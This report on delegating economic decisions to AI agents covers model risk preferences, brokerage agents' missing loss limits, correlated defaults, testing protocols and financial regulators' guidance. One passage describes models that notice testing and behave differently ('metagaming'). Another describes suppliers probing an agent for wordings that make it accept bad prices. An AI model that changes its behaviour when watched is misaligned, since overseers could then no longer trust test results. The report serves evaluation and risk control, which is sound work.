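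A model's default level of risk-taking would be easier to detect and correct if it stayed the same across tasks. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, *AI as Decision-Maker*, by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, found that models' risk-taking was stable across a variety of tasks. But Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models were much more cautious with a pension fund than with abstract gambles, so a client can't assume that a result from one task applies to another.

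*Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) reports that professional advisers adjusted their recommendations to the client, but that their own risk aversion and income also influenced those recommendations. Rumpf and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. According to Choukhmane and colleagues' summary, the models responded far more strongly to a client's risk preferences than people did, but their recommendations also varied considerably at random. A model's advice may therefore follow a client's stated preference more closely than a person's would, but the client has reason to ask more than once.

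### Agents that place orders

An agent with access to a client's brokerage account can act on its own recommendation, even one the client would have ignored. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that half of the 14 brokers in a September 2026 review ran their own connections for AI agents.

When Robinhood opened to customers' agents in May, a client could tell an agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). That instruction doesn't specify how much risk to take, since a diversified portfolio can be cautious or bold. Roberts reports that users of the trading agents Robinhood launched in September can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Because measured risk aversion differs between models, this choice may affect how much risk the agent takes.

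Robinhood keeps the money for customers' own agents in a separate account, notifies the customer of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. The separate account limits how much an agent can invest in stocks, but a notification arrives only after the trade.

Options can make mistakes much more expensive. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price until a certain date, and its seller has to honour that right. Someone who sells the right to buy a stock they don't own can lose an unlimited amount, because the stock's price can rise without limit. Traders usually cap such losses by holding the stock or buying another option. In one of Wang and Saxena's examples, a pair of options can lose at most $400, while the riskier one alone can lose $9,900. An agent that is inconsistent about whether the protection is worth its price could therefore expose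 its client to a loss about 25 times as large.

Wang and Saxena examined 26 options-trading systems, of which 22 could place orders. They included eight interfaces that brokers provide for agents.

| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can trade without a required human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unlimited loss | 13 of 26 |
| Enforce a limit on orders outside the model | 10 of 22 |
| Calculate and enforce a maximum loss before a trade | 4 of 22 |
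| Verify the sources of the text they read | 0 of 26 |

Agents could incur unlimited losses through six of the eight broker interfaces. Robinhood's interface prevents this because it doesn't let agents sell uncovered options. The study relied on public documentation and code, so some systems may have safeguards that their developers haven't described. It also identified possible losses without measuring how often they happen. People have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 2018, a fund that had sold uncovered natural-gas options told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

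### When many clients share one default

Human advisers differ in their preferences, so their mistakes partly offset one another across clients. If millions of clients use the same model, its default can push all of them in the same direction.

Models seem to give similar advice to very different people. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same portfolio problem to leading models for households in 21 countries, in each country's language. The advice varied mainly by model and was nearly uniform across countries, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. *One Size Fits None*, a study of GPT-4o with 1,000 invented clients, found that the model relied on simple rules. Giving it tools made the portfolios better diversified but the recommendations more alike.

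Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*. They tested 32 models with 64 investor profiles and found that the advice generally took important investor characteristics into account. Their profiles stated the investor's risk preferences, but many of Choukhmane and colleagues' participants didn't state theirs, so the default may matter most for clients who say little about themselves.

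An agent that recommends the same allocation to every client can be right on average but wrong for most of them. Suppose three clients should have 30%, 60% and 90% of their savings in stocks, and an agent gives each of them 60%. The average is correct, but if stocks fall by 40%, the most cautious client loses 24% of their savings instead of 12%. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* similarly warns against judging models only by their average recommendations.

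Similar behaviour could also affect markets. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that a gap between price and fair value could explain. If what remains has a variance of σ² for each agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of the average across N agents is

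ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

As N grows, the part divided by N shrinks toward zero, but ρσ² stays. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and ρσ² was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, but the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so this trend is less certain than the statistical tests suggest.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single stock. When the models had accurate information, prices followed fair value more closely as models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model read the same false commentary that the stock was overvalued, the average pricing error in a market of only models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

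*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates wealth-management agents trading 20 stocks. Kohli calculates that if agents' use of models is as concentrated as chatbot use, where one provider has about 80% of the market, the agents' views are only about as diverse as those of two independent investors. In the simulation, these shared views mostly moved money from one stock to another. Sharp falls in the whole market came mainly from automatic rules that made many agents sell when prices dropped or became volatile. Varying the rules, slowing down trades and pausing agents' trading under stress reduced these falls by 63%, while spreading clients across more providers made almost no difference.

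Kohli's simulation gives clients different targets, from 30% to 90% in stocks, so it doesn't test a shared attitude to risk. Ross and colleagues studied trading decisions, not how much risk clients should take. Both market results also come from simulations, so although there is evidence that models give many clients similar advice, there is none yet that a shared default has moved a real market.

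This could happen through a model update, for example. Suppose agents that manage $100 billion keep 65% of it in stocks by default, and a new version of their model lowers this to 60%. The agents would sell $5 billion of stocks, although no client's circumstances or wishes had changed.

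## What should be shown before an economic decision is delegated

Testing an agent and fixing any problems found take time and money, so a firm should first ask whether the job requires coherent preferences.

### Which jobs need coherent preferences?

Suppose a factory lets an agent order spare parts, and the agent often has to choose between a cheaper part and one that arrives sooner. If all its test choices fit a single dollar value for avoiding a day's delay, such as $200, the factory can predict how the agent will choose between new offers. If the value is $50 in some tests and $400 in others, the factory has little basis for predicting those choices.

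Coherence also gives auditors something to check when a question has no right answer. Andrews points out that once a set of choices has passed a test of all the axioms, no further test of those choices can show them to be irrational by that standard.

A failed coherence test is informative too. If the factory puts one value on a day's delay and the agent's answers imply two, at least one of those answers is wrong for the factory. Ford and colleagues make the same point about clients' preferences in general. An auditor can therefore detect an error without knowing the right value.

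Coherence protects against exploitation as well, but this matters mainly when an agent deals directly with sellers who can study it.

Coherence does not make an agent good. As Andrews warns, the beliefs and goals behind perfectly rational choices could both be terrible, and greater coherence would then only make the agent pursue a bad aim more reliably.

A complete ranking isn't always desirable either. If Thornley is right that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, a gap can be useful. When the factory has never decided how to weigh a lower price against a supplier's poor safety record, the agent should ask someone instead of inventing an answer.

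A firm can also take the trade-off away from the model. For example, a lender could have the model read payslips and bank statements, then let a fixed formula approve anyone whose debt payments are at most 40% of income. Applicants with the same figures would get the same decision, so the lender would mainly have to check that the model reads the documents correctly.

Reading the application can still require judgement. Suppose an applicant earns $4,500 a month plus $500 in overtime and pays $1,900 a month on debts. If the model counts the overtime, the payments are 38% of income and the formula approves the loan. If it doesn't, they are 42% and the formula refuses. A model that counts overtime for one applicant but not for another gives the formula inconsistent data, so similar applicants can get different decisions.

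Hard limits reduce the need for coherence by making mistakes less harmful. An agent that reorders printer paper from an approved list, for up to $50 a time, can't do much damage even if its choices are erratic. But the agent still has to choose among the options a limit allows. A rule that keeps a client's portfolio between 30% and 90% in stocks leaves most of the decision to the agent.

| Delegated task | Need for coherent preferences | Most important evidence |
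|---|---|---|
| Reading documents for a fixed formula | Low | Accuracy, and equal treatment of unclear items |
| Small purchases within tight limits | Low | Limits that work even if the model fails |
| Advising a client who makes the final choice | Moderate | A good fit with the client, and questions when the client's wishes are unclear |
| Investing or buying without approval | High | A trade-off that matches the client's under different wordings |
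| Ranking applicants or patients | High | The same ranking whatever the order, the wording or the rest of the batch |
| Bargaining with sellers who can study the agent | High | Resistance to people who search for its mistakes |

### Stating a trade-off and measuring the agent's

When a job does need coherent preferences, testing should start with whether the principal's instructions are specific enough to judge the agent's choices. For example, a choice can be checked against "pay up to $200 to get a part one day sooner" but not against "balance cost and speed." National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* similarly advises banks to describe an AI system's purpose and limits in testable terms, including when it needs approval and when it must hand a decision to a person.

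Writing the instruction may reveal that the principal has no single trade-off. If the production manager would pay $300 to save a day and the finance manager only $100, they have to agree on a figure or tell the agent to ask whenever the price falls between the two. Later tests can check the agent against a clear instruction, but the instruction itself may be wrong. For example, both managers' figures would be too low if a stopped machine costs the factory $1,000 a day.

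The factory then measures the agent's trade-off by offering it pairs of quotes whose delivery times differ by one day and raising the price of the faster part until the agent stops choosing it. The set-up should match the one the agent will use at work, including the model version, instructions, tools, reasoning setting and page layout, because rewording alone considerably changed some of Buchanan and Foster's estimates. Testing the agent with and without the $200 figure shows whether it follows the figure and what it does otherwise.

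Buchanan and Foster recommend their published code as a protocol for testing agents. Its questions are about portfolios and it takes a single token as the answer, so the factory would have to adapt it to supplier quotes and to an agent that reasons before answering.

An agent that switches near $200 has the right trade-off for this kind of quote. It may still have the wrong trade-off for anything the instruction leaves out, such as a longer warranty. If the agent switches at a different amount, the factory can rewrite the instruction or fine-tune the model, then measure again.

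The next test is whether the agent still values a day at $200 when the order and wording change. The order of the options changed the choices of Buchanan and Foster's models most often when the two options were equally good, so the factory should include many pairs in which a day costs close to $200. It should also record how much money each mistake wastes, because mistakes near a tie waste little, as when an agent pays $210 for a day worth $200.

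Ford and colleagues offer their own method as a reusable audit. The tester fixes the questions before seeing any answers and reports contradictions in dollars as well as their statistical significance, because a test with enough repeats will detect differences too small to matter. They treat each numerical answer as a sum:

answer = value under the best-fitting utility function + persistent error + random error

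Suppose the agent's estimate of what a day is worth has a persistent error of $60 and a random error with a standard deviation of $90. Averaging 100 answers cuts the standard deviation of the random error to $9 but leaves the $60 error unchanged. The tester has to ask differently to expose that error, for instance by requesting a price instead of a choice. Even then, a passing result applies only to the items, questions and prompts tested.

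### From test questions to real orders

An agent can pass all these tests and still buy parts that nobody at the factory would have chosen. To check for this, the factory can take 100 past orders, hide which parts it bought, and have the agent and two experienced buyers each choose independently.

The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the agent agrees with a buyer on 84 of the 100 orders, but in 70 of them one quote was cheaper and faster, and both the agent and the buyer chose it. Only the other 30 orders involved a trade-off, and the agent agreed with the buyer on 14 of those, which is no better than chance.

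Comparing the two buyers' choices shows how much agreement is realistic. If they agree on only 60% of the difficult orders, the factory shouldn't expect the agent to match either of them on 90%. High agreement shows that the agent can stand in for the staff, but the agent may also copy their mistakes. When the agent and a buyer differ, a manager can judge the two choices without knowing which one came from the agent.

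A simulation tests the agent on the whole job. The factory gives the agent a copy of its purchasing system, with realistic supplier pages and no real money, and has it find quotes, compare them and place orders. This can reveal problems that isolated questions miss, such as an agent that overlooks delivery fees or always compares the first two results on a page. It also checks whether the preferences found in the earlier tests influence the agent's work.

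The agent may behave differently once the orders are real, partly because it may notice when it is being tested. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian news article on OpenAI's testing methods, describes this problem. Real behaviour can be better than test behaviour. OpenAI found that models with high scores for "metagaming" (roughly, playing to the test) heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. The company recommends making test environments as realistic as possible and combining fixed tests with observation of real use and deliberate attempts to cause failures.

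The factory can then allow real orders of up to $500 each and $5,000 a month. The payment system should enforce these limits, because an agent that misjudges an order may also misjudge whether a limit applies. Wang and Saxena found that fewer than half of the options-trading systems that could place orders had such a limit.

Good results at this stage show that the agent can deal with real suppliers on small orders, but not how it will handle a $50,000 machine. The models in Mikaelson and colleagues' study became more cautious as the stakes rose, so the factory should raise the limits in steps and measure the agent's trade-off again at each step.

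### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the agent makes no serious mistakes in 300 trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. The factory can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10%, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1%.

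A failure rate of 1% may be too high. An agent that places 10,000 orders a year could fail on 100 of them and still be within the bound. Testing on real orders is also slow under a spending limit. If the average order costs $100, a monthly limit of $5,000 allows only 50 orders, and 300 orders would take six months, so most of the trials will have to come from simulation.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the factory runs 30 orders ten times each and the agent gives nearly the same answer to each order every time, the factory learns little more than it would from 30 trials, and the bound is close to 10%. This is a realistic concern because GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment.

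The trials must also resemble the real work. If emergencies make up 2% of orders, 300 randomly chosen trials will include about six. Even if all six succeed, the failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as 39%, so the factory should test emergencies separately.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the factory rewrites the prompt to fix that failure, it needs 300 new cases, because a run without failures on the old ones may show only that the new prompt works on those cases.

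These bounds hold only if future quotes come from the same mix as the test quotes, so none of them holds against a supplier who searches for the agent's mistakes. Suppose one in every 10,000 ways of wording a quote makes the agent accept a terrible price. There is a 97% chance that 300 random trials will find none of these wordings. But a supplier with access to the same model can automatically try 30,000 wordings and has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The supplier can then use it in every quote, and the agent will fail almost every time.

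The factory can first hire people, or use other AI agents, to search for such wordings. If they find one, the factory can fix the problem. If they find none, that result depends on their methods, access and budget, and can't be converted into a failure rate. The spending limits still matter because they cap the loss whatever the supplier writes.

### Testing again after a change

A new model version, prompt or tool can change the agent's trade-off, so the factory should repeat the tests after each one. The factory also needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

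In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran one model ten times on the same 150 maths problems, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 percentage points, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a real change in the model.

A test that compares the two runs problem by problem found no significant change in any pair. For the factory, such a test would count only the orders on which the old and new agents choose differently. Suppose there are 24 of these among 300 orders. If the new agent picks the faster part in 13 of them and the slower one in 11, the difference could easily be due to chance. If it picks the faster part in 20 and the slower one in four, its trade-off has almost certainly shifted, even though the two agents made the same choice on 92% of the orders.

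Using the same orders each time makes these comparisons possible, but developers may gradually tune the agent to them. The factory should therefore add some new orders to every round. If a retest finds no change, a large one is unlikely, but the retest could have missed a small change or one in a situation that the orders don't cover.

### What financial supervisors ask for

No financial supervisor in the United States or Britain appears to require tests of an agent's preferences. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI and sets no enforceable standards, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still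 apply to generative and agentic AI.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, followed in November. Its title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework links the strength of a bank's controls to what an agent can do and how much harm it could cause. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

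Parts of the OCC's supervisory framework resemble the tests described here. It covers an agent's purpose and permitted actions, and suggests limits on how fast an agent can act and ways to shut it down. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC also recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change its behaviour.

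The OCC's supervisory framework also encourages banks to consider whether a system responds differently to similar prompts, according to Ballard Spahr's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Banks’ Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). This is the closest it comes to a test of coherence. But an agent would do well on this test even if it made the same bad trade-off for every borrower or client, however they worded their requests. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

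US regulators have also been asking banks about limits on agents, human involvement, records of decisions and how to shut agents down, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has asked for advice on how examiners can tell a controlled experiment from unsafe adoption. A trial with capped stakes and written criteria for raising the cap would probably qualify as a controlled experiment.

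Michigan's regulator comes closest among the states to demanding consistency. It expects financial firms' decisions, including those involving AI, not to be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory", according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). A lender whose approvals depended on the order in which applications were reviewed would struggle to meet that standard, but the article doesn't mention a specific test.

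FINRA, which oversees American brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its December 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its concerns include agents that exceed their authority and decisions that nobody can reconstruct (Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*). FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) states that it creates no new requirements and that existing rules apply to AI. A FINRA executive also said in October that AI doesn't change firms' supervisory obligations (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

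In its November 24 guidance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects firms to show that they understand their AI systems, how much autonomy those systems have, and the risks and controls involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent.

The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the guidance also refers to the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. A firm could help show that it meets this duty by comparing an agent's trade-offs with its customers' own choices, although the reported guidance doesn't call for this. The FCA's AI Lab helps firms test agentic products, so firms might be able to try the comparison there.

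In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would also cover AI agents. Under the proposal, firms would assess how much harm each use of AI could cause, how complex it is and how heavily they rely on it. A firm could make all three assessments of an investment agent without measuring how much risk the agent takes when a client hasn't specified a level of risk.
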